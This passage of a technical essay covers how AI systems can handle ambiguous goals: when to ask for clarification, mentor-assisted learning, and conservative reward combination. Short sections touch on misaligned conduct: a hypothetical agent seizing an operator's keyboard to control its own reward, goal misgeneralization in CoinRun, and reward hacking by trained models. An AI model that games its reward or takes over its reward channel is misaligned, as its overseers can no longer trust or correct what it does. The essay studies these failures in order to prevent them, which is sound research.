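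If the system doesn't ask, the risky act has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, so it should take the safe act and score 4. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it can take the risky act under R1 and the safe act under R2, for an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The value of information is the expected score with the answer minus the best expected score without it, which here is 8.2 − 4 = 4.2. The system should ask if asking lowers its score by less than 4.2.

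| Probability of R1 | Best act without asking | Score without asking | Score with asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | safe | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 70% | safe | 4 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| 90% | either | 4 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| 99% | risky | 9.4 | 9.94 | 0.54 |

Asking is most valuable when the system's probability for R1 is 90%, where the two acts tie. It is less valuable at 50%, even though the system is least sure there which candidate is right. If asking takes 1 point off the score, the system will ask whenever its probability for R1 is between about 17% and 98%.

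At 99% confidence in R1, the system takes the risky act without asking. This is sensible if R1 is correct in 99% of such cases. But if the system is overconfident and R1 is correct in only 70% of them, it will score −8 on average, when it could have scored 8.2 by asking. The answer is worth 16.2 points per case, but the system calculates 0.54 because it uses its mistaken probability. The system therefore asks less as its confidence grows, whether or not that confidence is justified.

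An answer has no value if all the candidate reward functions recommend the same action. A CoinRun agent that can collect the coin on its way to the right-hand end doesn't need to ask whether its designers wanted it to get the coin or reach the end. The divergence that Armstrong proposed for measuring reward splintering equals the value of information, provided that the candidates' weights add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities.

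One answer can also settle many cases. If the same doubt will come up 1,000 times, an answer worth 0.54 each time is worth 540 in total, but a system that calculates the value one case at a time would never ask. The chance to reuse an answer is a reason to ask about the concept ("Does this label refer to the lung or the tube?") and not just about the case ("What should I do with this X-ray?").

### Questions that separate reward functions

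*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) presents a way to choose questions about a reward function. In its example, Alice is programming an assistant to buy flights. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she tells the assistant to consider only the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stopovers, the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. Because the assistant never wrongly chooses an overnight flight in her tests, she forgets to penalise those, and it buys one the next time it shops.

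An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's reward function as evidence only about the flights she tested it on. The assistant can infer that the $7 flight was the best of those, but it still doesn't know what she thinks of overnight flights. In the active version, the assistant asks her to choose between two other reward functions, one that would lead it to pick the $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to pick an $8 daytime flight. She would rather have the $7 flight than either, but she prefers the $8 flight to the $6 one, so the assistant can infer that overnight flights deserve a penalty. The method learns from comparisons between second-rate options, which Alice's finished reward function doesn't provide.

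The assistant starts with a probability that each possible reward function is the true one, and updates these probabilities after each answer. It assumes that Alice usually picks well but sometimes makes mistakes. If the true reward is *r*, she picks option *w* with a probability proportional to exp(β *V*(*w*)), where *V*(*w*) is the score that *r* gives to the behaviour *w* would produce. The larger β is, the more reliably she picks the better option. The experiments use β = 0.5, which means that she picks the better of two options about 73% of the time when their scores differ by 2 points.

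The assistant chooses the question with the largest expected information gain,

*H*(answer) − average of *H*(answer | *r*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the average runs over the possible true rewards. The first term favours questions whose answers the assistant can't predict. The second excludes questions that are unpredictable only because Alice herself would be guessing. If she would toss a coin whatever her true reward, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero.

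Unlike the value of information, information gain ignores the stakes. In the earlier example, a truthful answer provides 1 bit when R1 has a probability of 50% and only 0.47 bits at 90%, although the answer at 90% is worth nearly twice as many points. Information gain is convenient when nobody knows yet which decisions the reward function will guide, but a system that relies on it may ask about differences that never affect what the system does.

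Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on shopping tasks with 100 flights, each with 20 features, and on a grid where an agent had to approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. The system usually started with a million possible reward functions and asked 20 questions. Both random questions and questions the system chose did better than ordinary inverse reward design, but the chosen questions led to better decisions in new environments. Their advantage over random questions grew over time, because a random question is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains.

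Two reward functions that differ in many ways can be hard to compare, so the team also tried asking Alice to set one or a few weights while the rest stayed fixed. This worked well but took more computation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on the method, kept only the multiple-choice questions because of performance problems.

In these experiments, "Alice" was a program that made mistakes according to the same formula, with the same β, that the system used to interpret its answers. The system therefore had a perfect model of Alice's unreliability, so a real designer would be harder to interpret.

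The other main limit, which matters more for concept extrapolation, is that the method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. This is because Alice judges each reward function by the behaviour it produces there. The method also can't learn separate weights for two features that always appear together, like the coin and the right-hand end in CoinRun's training levels. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments to expose such features.

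### Correcting a classifier in words

People can also correct a concept before the system has identified anything to ask about. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) lets people describe a classifier's mistakes in a few words, then retrains the classifier automatically. Lee and Finn worked on it after DivDis.

The interface shows images from one class, with the ones the classifier got right on one side and the ones it got wrong on the other. In the demonstration, every image is a square, but the ones it got right are blue and the ones it got wrong are red. The user completes a sentence saying what the AI often gets wrong, here with "red". CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase fits an image, then sorts the images by whether they match. The interface displays the result with a score from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase separates mistakes from successes, so the user can try again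 with "crimson" or a different idea.

CLIP then splits the training images of that class in the same way, and the system retrains the classifier's final layer to minimise the larger of the two groups' average losses. If the classifier does well on blue squares and badly on red ones, it can reduce that loss only by getting better at red squares. The retraining uses no new images.

The team recruited 26 non-experts, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. The table compares the results with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which needs every training image to be labelled for the misleading feature. The portraits task is to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities.

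| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Portraits, worst group | Portraits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

The result on portraits is impressive for under three minutes' work. On Waterbirds, the average participant improved worst-group accuracy by 6.4 percentage points but reduced average accuracy by 11.9, which many users would consider a bad trade. These figures also use each participant's best phrase, chosen by worst-group accuracy. Calculating that accuracy requires the group labels that Clarify is supposed to make unnecessary.

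The researchers then used the tool themselves on ImageNet and found 31 misconceptions that they believe nobody had reported. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2%. They also tried a tool that proposes such phrases without human help. Its top suggestions often just described the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep, and retraining with them made the difficult images slightly harder to classify.

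Clarify works only if the labelled data contains some exceptions to the spurious correlation. If there are none, a drain detector makes no mistakes for the user to look at. Even if the user typed "no tube", the data would contain no examples of collapsed lungs without tubes to give more weight to. The tool might still help with the real hospital data, where the correlation was incomplete, though Lee, Lam and colleagues warn that CLIP has limited coverage of medical images.

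### An agent that asked too late

Clarify relies on people to notice the problem, but a deployed agent has to notice it itself, early enough for help to be useful. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether agents can do this in CoinRun.

The researchers trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then put it in levels with the coin in random places. They trained a second agent on the random levels to act as a mentor, standing in for a human supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor supplied the next move.

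The first agent chooses each move from a probability distribution over the possible moves. The team tried five rules for when to ask, all based on that distribution. One rule made the agent ask when its most likely move had a low probability, and another when the distribution was very spread out. They set each rule's threshold from the agent's behaviour in training, so a threshold at the 20th percentile made it ask on roughly 20% of steps. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

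All five rules helped the agent reach the coin more often than it did alone, even when it rarely asked, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after passing the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent became uncertain only when it reached the end and the level didn't finish.

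They next tried an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual an observation is compared with those from training. One version used the raw image, where the coin takes up only a few pixels, and did barely better than the first five rules. Another used the agent's internal representation of the scene and did clearly better, but its requests had no detectable connection with the coin either.

An agent that asked at random, with the same probability on every step, did significantly better than the five uncertainty rules and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Random requests come throughout a level, so the mentor has a chance to guide the agent before it passes the coin.

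To see how much better a rule could do, the team trained two helpers directly on the random levels, which wouldn't be possible in a real deployment. Each helper decided at every step whether to use the agent's move or the mentor's, and both did much better than any other method. The first received the raw image and asked for help on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and on none when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation and asked for help on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one, usually near ledges, where coins were often found.

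Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent probably doesn't represent the coin. During training it could succeed by going right, so it didn't need to track the coin. If they are right, adjusting the threshold wouldn't fix the problem, because the agent lacks the information that should trigger a question. These were small agents trained by one method, so the result may not apply to systems with richer models of the world. Still, it is direct evidence that a competent agent can be unable to recognise when it should ask.

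The agent also asked which move to make rather than which goal to pursue. It learned nothing from the answers, so it would need the same help on the next level. Armstrong's group needed only one human choice in its own 2023 CoinRun experiment, because that choice was between goals.

### Guarantees where mistakes are irreversible

An agent that asks for help too late in CoinRun loses a coin, but the same delay in surgery could kill a patient. Benjamin Plaut, who also worked on the mentor study, and several colleagues have examined under what conditions an agent can provably avoid irreversible mistakes by asking for help.

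Trial and error can't provide such a guarantee. Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't find out which is which by trying one without risking permanent low reward, so it needs a mentor who knows. But even with a mentor it can't ask about everything, and small risks add up. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

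*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) first proves that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action. An answer about one region gives no information about the others, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

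A guarantee is possible under further assumptions. The first, local generalization, is that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If π is the mentor's policy and μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, then for some constant *L*,

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′).

If *L* is 0.2 and two situations are 0.1 apart, applying advice from one to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02. Another assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The agent must also be able to measure distances between situations.

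The algorithm repeats these steps:

- A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
- The agent finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action.
- If that situation is too far away, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
- With a small fixed probability, the agent asks even in a familiar situation, and the learning algorithm uses the answer to correct itself.

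The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. As the run gets longer, the agent's total chance of catastrophe gets arbitrarily close to the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor approaches zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the mentor doesn't have to be perfect.

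The number of questions could still be very large. For a run of *T* steps in situations described by *n* numbers, the upper bound grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Without constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when *n* is 1, 534,000 when it is 10 and 934,000 when it is 100. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs perfect distance measurements, which amounts to a perfect out-of-distribution detector.

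The distance measure is the part most likely to fail for splintered concepts. If an agent encodes a CoinRun level without the coin, a level with the coin in the middle may look almost identical to one with the coin at the end. The mentor's advice for one would be wrong for the other, so local generalization fails in that encoding and the guarantee no longer holds. The random questions offer some protection, as they did for Trinh's agent, because they don't depend on the agent noticing anything unusual. Designers who don't trust a system's confidence could have it ask some of its allotted questions at random.

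### Whether coding agents ask

Language models can generate questions, so their users don't have to specify every step. Recent work on clarification has focused on coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs to carry out a request.

Some of the questions agents ask are much better than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) records one agent, built on GLM-5.3, that was given a vague task about access logs, said it had no concrete goal and asked the user to specify one. Another, which had to filter bank transactions, asked which company's transactions to look for, where to save the results and what format to use. A user could answer these questions in a sentence or two, but would have to work out what information the first agent needed.

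According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a good question is one that the user can answer and whose answer is likely to improve the result. Someone who reports that a website crashes can probably describe what they clicked, but may not know which function failed. The paper uses 700 underspecified software tasks to estimate how much different kinds of information contribute to success. It assumes that clarification can help, but warns that extra questions can waste the user's time without improving the program, because irrelevant answers offset the useful information.

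Agents sometimes ask too few questions and sometimes too many. According to *CONTRA* (2026), models that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An older system, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs for the same request and asks about differences in their behaviour, which leads to many unnecessary questions. This resembles the problem of classifiers disagreeing about irrelevant features.

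CONTRA first checks that each possible question is relevant and hasn't already been answered. It then writes and runs programs for the alternative answers. Suppose a user asks for a list of customers sorted by name, and the agent wonders whether capital letters should come first. If both versions of the program produce the same list, the agent can drop the question. This is a rough version of the value of information that uses a change in the program's behaviour instead of a change in score. The paper tested the method with agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports the best balance between missed and unnecessary questions among the methods it compared.

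Training can also help. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when clarification is valuable. On a benchmark of clear and vague instructions, it asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. The second figure is more informative because an agent that always asked would get 100% on the first. *CLEAT* also notes that methods with similar rates of asking can differ substantially in accuracy. Training also improved abstention in Tsvilodub and colleagues' models.

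Benchmarks are harder to compare when their instructions differ. *ClarEval* (2026) removes or obscures details in clear programming problems, but its prompt tells the agent to ask questions if important information is missing. It therefore tests how well agents clarify when told to, which may be weak evidence of whether they would ask unprompted, as the models in Su and Cardie's study rarely did.

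*SWE-Clar* (2026) is designed to measure how much clarification improves the finished product. It gives models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same 100 tasks, each to build software from scratch for a client whose requirements are incomplete, and compares different requirement conditions. It scores how well the agent understood the requirements separately from whether the software passes its tests. Separate scores are useful because an agent might ask good questions and then write bad code, or guess correctly without asking.

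The client in SWE-Clar is another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which also acts as supervisor and judge. *Asking What Matters* also uses a simulated user, active inverse reward design used a simulated designer, and the CoinRun study used a simulated mentor. Simulated people make experiments cheap and repeatable, but unlike real people, they don't get annoyed, and they usually have access to the right answer. Clarify, the main exception here, used human participants, who varied widely in how much they helped.

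### Bad answers and leading questions

Some participants in the Clarify study gave answers that were too general to use, or described the class instead of the mistake. For the bird classifier, participants gave useful phrases such as "forest" and "water", but also "birds", "eyes" and "wings". Some participants noticed only very obvious features, such as a large object in the picture.

Errors like these quickly reduce the value of asking. In the example with R1 at 70%, a truthful answer was worth 4.2 points. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, asking is worth 2.16 points. If the person is wrong 20% of the time, there is a 56% chance that R1 is correct and the person says so, a 6% chance that the person says R1 when R2 is correct, and a 38% chance that the person says R2. The expected score is then 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 50 + 0.38 × 4 = 4.12, only 0.12 more than the safe act scores.

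These figures are for a system that uses the person's actual error rate. If it instead treats every answer as certain and the person is wrong 30% of the time, it scores 2.08, barely half of what it would get by always choosing the safe option.

The wording of a question can cause similar damage. Suppose the system asks "You want R1, don't you?" and the person says yes to be agreeable. The answer contains no information, but a system that relies on it will take the risky act and score −8 on average. Multiple-choice questions can mislead more subtly. A person who has to choose between two wrong reward functions will pick the less bad one, and the system will become more confident in it. Adding "neither" as an option would at least let the person report that the right candidate is missing.

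Every question also interrupts someone. Trinh and colleagues left this burden out of their agent's reward because it varies so much between applications. Instead, they compared methods when they asked equally often. A person who gets too many questions may start approving things without reading them, so an unnecessary question can lead to a worse answer to the next important one.

Showing people what their answer would lead to can catch misunderstandings. For example, Clarify sorts the images by the user's phrase, and active inverse reward design lets Alice compare the flights each reward function would buy. This works as long as the person can judge the consequences, which is harder to assume when the system is much more capable than they are.

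## Acting when nobody can answer

Sometimes a system can't get an answer in time, or the people it would ask don't have one. It then has to act while several candidate extrapolations remain possible. Ideally it finds a conservative policy, one that is acceptable under all of them. To look for one, it needs a rule for combining the candidates' scores.

### Three rules and two options

Suppose R1 and R2 are equally likely to be the reward function the designers meant. Option A scores 100 under R1 and 1 under R2, while option B scores 30 under both.

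| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (100 + 1) ÷ 2 = 50.5 | 30 | A |
| Worst case | 1 | 30 | B |
| Sum of logarithms | ln 100 + ln 1 = 4.6 | ln 30 + ln 30 = 6.8 | B |

Under the average, a large gain on one candidate makes up for near-total failure on the other. The worst-case rule depends only on the lowest score, so it would reject A even if A scored a million under R1. The logarithmic rule falls between these two. Every doubling counts equally, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 50 to 100, and the rule would switch to A only if A scored more than 900 under R1.

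The rules also differ in how they depend on probabilities. The average selects A when R1's probability is above about 29%, and weighting the logarithms by probability selects A when it is above about 74%. The worst-case rule selects B whenever R2 is on the list, however unlikely R2 is.

Armstrong suggested summing logarithms in his AXRP interview, and he has applied the idea to the happiness videos. Suppose an AI could use its resources to produce 100 units of video, 10 units of human happiness, or a mix of the two. Maximizing the average would put everything into video, because each unit takes fewer resources. Maximizing the sum of logarithms would split the resources evenly, producing 50 units of video and 5 of happiness. The worst-case rule would produce about 9 units of each, with 91% of the resources going to happiness. Both cautious rules produce some human happiness, but summing logarithms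 spends half the resources on videos nobody wanted.

The argument for using logarithms is that human preferences usually have diminishing returns. Armstrong says that nobody knows the right balance between liberty and the absence of pain, but that a vast range of trade-offs between them would produce very good worlds. He still calls conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method".

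### Scales, zero points and negative scores

The example assumes that a point under R1 is worth the same as a point under R2. We can't check this from the training data, because multiplying all of a reward function's scores by 100, or adding 100 to each, usually doesn't change which behaviour scores best. The table applies both changes to R2 alone.

| Change to R2 | A's scores | B's scores | Average | Worst case | Logarithms |
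|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 and 1 | 30 and 30 | A | B | B |
| Multiply by 100 | 100 and 100 | 30 and 3,000 | B | A | B |
| Add 100 | 100 and 101 | 30 and 130 | A | A | A |

The average depends on the relative scales of the candidates but not on their zero points. Taking logarithms removes the dependence on scale, because multiplying R2 by 100 adds the same 4.6 to both options, but it makes the zero point matter, because moving it changes how large a loss looks. The worst-case rule depends on both scale and zero point.

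Averaging the scores or taking the worst case works with negative scores, but taking logarithms requires positive ones. As a score approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a near-zero score under one improbable candidate can rule out an option that scores well under all the others. Designers who use logarithms therefore have to set the zero point below every outcome they want to consider, and their choice can change the decision, as the last row of the table shows.

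One natural choice is to assign a score of zero to the outcome of the system doing nothing. Scores then measure improvement over inaction, and the logarithms exclude any option that scores worse than inaction under even one candidate.

### Candidates that are exact opposites

The goals of making paperclips and promoting human flourishing are easy to combine, since a world can have more of both. Armstrong concedes that conservative combination doesn't really work when the candidate goals are strictly opposed, as with human flourishing and extreme suffering. The candidates in Filan's example are opposed in the same way, since one favors a high bank balance and the other a low one.

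Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and R2 is always 100 minus R1. Every option then averages 50, so the average can't rank them. Maximizing the worst-case score or the sum of the logarithms leads to an outcome that scores 50 under each candidate. That is a mediocre result if the scores measure a bank balance, but if they run from extreme suffering to flourishing, nobody should accept a world halfway between the two.

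Changing the rule doesn't solve this, because the system still needs a prior to exclude the opposite candidate or give it very little weight. A candidate with a probability of 1% can have almost no effect on a weighted average, but under the worst-case rule it has as much influence as any other unless a cut-off removes it.

### Terrain that the designer forgot

A system can apply these rules even when its designer wrote a single reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice has a robot that must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. Her training maps contain dirt, grass and targets. After deployment, the robot encounters lava, which her reward function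 doesn't cover.

The method assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that work well on her training maps. If *r* is the true reward, then

P(written reward | *r*) ∝ exp(β *V*(*r*)),

where *V*(*r*) is the score that *r* gives to the behaviour the written reward produces on those maps, and β again sets how reliable the robot assumes Alice to be. The robot uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each possible true reward. None of the training maps contains lava, so two candidates that differ only in their score for lava explain Alice's choice equally well, and both stay in play.

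Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses two cells of lava, and the detour takes 10 steps. If each lava cell is worth 0, −10 or +10 under three equally likely candidate reward functions, the direct route scores −6, −26 or +14, and the detour scores −10 under all of them. The direct route averages −6, so a robot that goes by the average drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over reward functions is the same as planning with their mean, so the robot gains nothing from knowing it is uncertain. A robot that uses the worst-case rule compares −26 with −10 and takes the detour.

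In tests on grid maps with 5% lava, the worst-case robot avoided lava much better than one that followed the written reward literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed. It also avoided lava when it had no "lava" feature, only 50 raw measurements of each cell.

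The robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some lava cells as targets, and the robot had to reason from those labels. Caution about rewards is of limited use if an earlier stage has removed the feature that distinguishes lava from targets.

### What the worst case is worse than

The worst-case rule leaves designers with two further choices. The first is whether to take the worst case over a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose one candidate scores lava at −10 and moss at +10, and another does the reverse. A route that crosses one cell of each scores 0 under both candidates, but −20 if each step gets its own worst case, which is a score neither candidate would give. The stepwise version still worked much better in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests. They suspect this is because the robot considered only a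 sample of the possible rewards, and the sample might not include one that penalised every unfamiliar terrain at once.

The second choice is the zero point. If designers shift the features so that one action always scores zero, the robot will pick that action unless another beats it under every candidate. The team compared several reference points. Giving the starting position a score of zero makes the robot stay there when the candidates disagree strongly. Giving zero to the mix of terrain from training makes it look for a route that resembles its training routes. Using the training mix worked best, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps for such a route to exist.

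Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, since it has no evidence about either. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this problem. Mindermann and colleagues later added such questions, but a robot that can't ask them will still avoid the gold.

### Assuming the worst about the world

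In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) apply the worst-case rule to entire models of the world that predict both the agent's observations and its rewards. The agent gives each model a probability and updates it as observations arrive. At every step, it adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. If the models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, an agent with β = 0.9 considers the first three and an agent with β = 0.98 considers the first four.

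Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it has a mentor who can choose actions for it. To decide whether to defer, it randomly picks one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. If that exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses. The mentor also chooses if all the agent's options have a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it defers approaches zero.

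Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Take any event *E* that a computer could recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / *w*,

where *w* is the prior probability of a particular world-model. This model is a copy of the true world up to the moment *E* happens, after which all rewards are zero forever.

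The proof depends on this copy. Until *E* happens, the copy makes exactly the same predictions as the true model, so any evidence against one is equally evidence against the other. If β is high enough, the copy will probably always be among the models the agent considers. Causing *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or defers to the mentor, even if the designers never described *E* or thought of it.

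However, β may have to be extremely close to 1. If *w* is one in a million, β = 0.99 gives a bound far below zero, which guarantees nothing. A 99% guarantee would need β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that having the mentor act for a long initial period could help, because this raises the probability of both the true model and its copy.

The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, the same realizability assumption that KWIK makes. Its guarantee protects people from a catastrophe only if the mentor wouldn't cause it either. Nobody can compute the agent's policy unless the set of models is very simple.

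The theorem doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, so it applies to the first cure for a disease as much as to the first disaster. The agent can still do more than imitate, because it can choose better than the mentor among actions that have precedents. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to pick the better one more than half the time.

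Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages wireheading. Suppose one model predicts reward from the number that an operator types on a keyboard, and another predicts it from how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent would score seizing the keyboard by the second model's prediction, which is low because the operators would be unhappy. Like Armstrong's hope for the happiness videos, this argument depends on the second model having a reasonable probability. Cohen and Hutter say they haven't settled the matter.

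### Caution only where the reward has splintered

Armstrong objects to designs like this one because β doesn't specify how cautious to be, or when. A value chosen to guard against rare disasters also constrains the agent in ordinary situations. He proposes tying caution to splintering instead. The AI acts normally while all the natural candidates agree, and becomes more conservative the more they disagree. He describes this as close to inverse reward design, except that he thinks of the reward as known and the features as uncertain.

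The sorting robot, for example, could handle ordinary rubes at full speed and set aside only the red furred cubes. This seems to me the better design in principle, because it limits the downsides of caution to the cases that need it. But the system has to notice those cases. The CoinRun agent in Trinh and colleagues' study mostly became uncertain after it had passed the coin, so an agent that relied on the same signal would usually not become careful until it reached the far wall.

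An AI can also avoid creating ambiguous situations. Armstrong notes on AXRP that highly intelligent chimpanzees would make human rights harder to apply, and that one possible response is not to create such edge cases.

He has another proposal for changes that never appear as candidates, like the replacement of people with cheerful robots. His feature-preserving reward is meant to keep features that never varied in training, such as being human, at their usual values. If *Q*(*e*) is the probability that the AI's model of the training data gives to an environment *e*, then log *Q*(*e*) is much lower for strange environments than for ordinary ones. In a simple version, the AI maximises

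*R*(*e*) + α log *Q*(*e*),

where *R* is the reward it learned in training and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 1, a world of happy people scores 8 and has a probability of 0.1, and a world of cheerful robots scores 10 and has a probability of one in a billion. The totals are 8 − 2.3 = 5.7 and 10 − 20.7 = −10.7, so the people stay.

Armstrong's first formula multiplies the terms instead, as (max *R* − *R*(*e*)) × log *Q*(*e*), where max *R* is the highest reward in training. Its flaw is that the first factor is zero for any environment that earns the maximum, so there is no penalty however strange the environment is. Robots cheerful enough to reach the maximum would therefore not be penalized.

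Armstrong considers the feature-preserving reward almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. The date is a feature too, and every date after training is outside the usual range, so the AI would be penalized just because of the date. If everyone in the training data shared some feature, the AI would also treat people without it as a defect. Designers could add more varied examples, such as robots with a low reward, or let chosen features like the date vary freely. For example, they could let digestion and brain activity vary separately so that a medical AI can concentrate on the brain. He warns that each such freedom adds new ways to go wrong.

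### Tests of cautious agents

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) build agents with adjustable caution. They train many neural networks to predict reward, then apply a rule called *k*-of-*N*: the agent repeatedly draws *N* of the networks and improves its policy for the *k* of them under which it does worst. The agent optimizes for the average across networks when *k* equals *N*, and for something close to the worst case when *k* is 1 and *N* is large. Other choices of *k* and *N* give levels of caution in between.

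In the first task, the agent earns 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly and 0 for a wrong answer. An eleventh action, which represents asking for help, always earns 0.25. The agent then sees pictures of clothes and letters, for which it has never received a reward. It isn't told that the eleventh action is safe, but the networks all predict the same reward for that action and tend to predict different rewards for the others.

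| Agent | Safe action on clothes | Safe action on letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-20, one policy for all images | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, one image at a time | 89% | 68% |

An agent with a single network chose the safe action on less than 2% of the clothing images. The cautious agents still classified 96–99% of ordinary digits correctly. The agent in the second row plans for the worst networks on each image, so the two rows differ for much the same reason as the route-wide and stepwise rules in inverse reward design. Most of that agent's remaining mistakes were on letters such as "o" and "s", which look like digits.

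Mohammedalamen and colleagues stress that caution depends on having the right uncertainty. Their networks differ only in random starting weights and the order of training examples. Pictures of clothes make such networks disagree, but a splintered concept may not, as happened with Teney and colleagues' 32 networks. If the networks agree, a worst-case rule won't produce caution.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, study a robot that waters plants and can't always observe its reward. In one version, it can ask to have a step monitored, at a penalty of 0.2 points. A robot that learned to predict the reward soon stopped asking and still watered well, while one that treated every missing reward as zero kept asking. But the robot could also wrongly extend its learned predictions to situations where it never observes a reward.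 Mohammedalamen and Bowling used the *k*-of-*N* rule to make it act cautiously there.

Another option is to minimise regret, the gap between the reward a policy gets and the most it could have got. In the original example, option A has regrets of 0 and 29, and option B has regrets of 70 and 0, so A has the smaller maximum regret. Adding a constant to R2 doesn't change this, but multiplying R2 by 100 does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses regret to choose training levels. An adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and these usually include a larger share of levels that separate the goal from the proxy than random sampling would give. In one game, agents trained this way pursued the intended goal even when only 1% of the original levels separated it from the proxy, whereas ordinary training failed. The method needs some levels that separate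 them, and the true reward on those levels, so it can't help when the goal and proxy are completely correlated.

Two papers describe methods that penalise uncertain choices directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score when an ensemble of models or a set of simulated human raters disagrees about it. A simple rule of this kind subtracts λ times the standard deviation from the average score. Option A has an average of 50.5 and a standard deviation of 49.5, so the rule switches to B once λ exceeds about 0.41. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) has a language model write several answers and penalises the unfamiliar ones before picking the best. It reports less reward hacking, meaning fewer answers that score well without being good. Because the penalty measures novelty, it can also reject a good answer that merely looks unusual.

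Caution at one stage of training might increase reward hacking at a later stage. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on human preferences, using three strengths of a setting meant to keep the model close to its starting point. They then trained each version further against a learned reward and measured its accuracy on maths problems. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the setting, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

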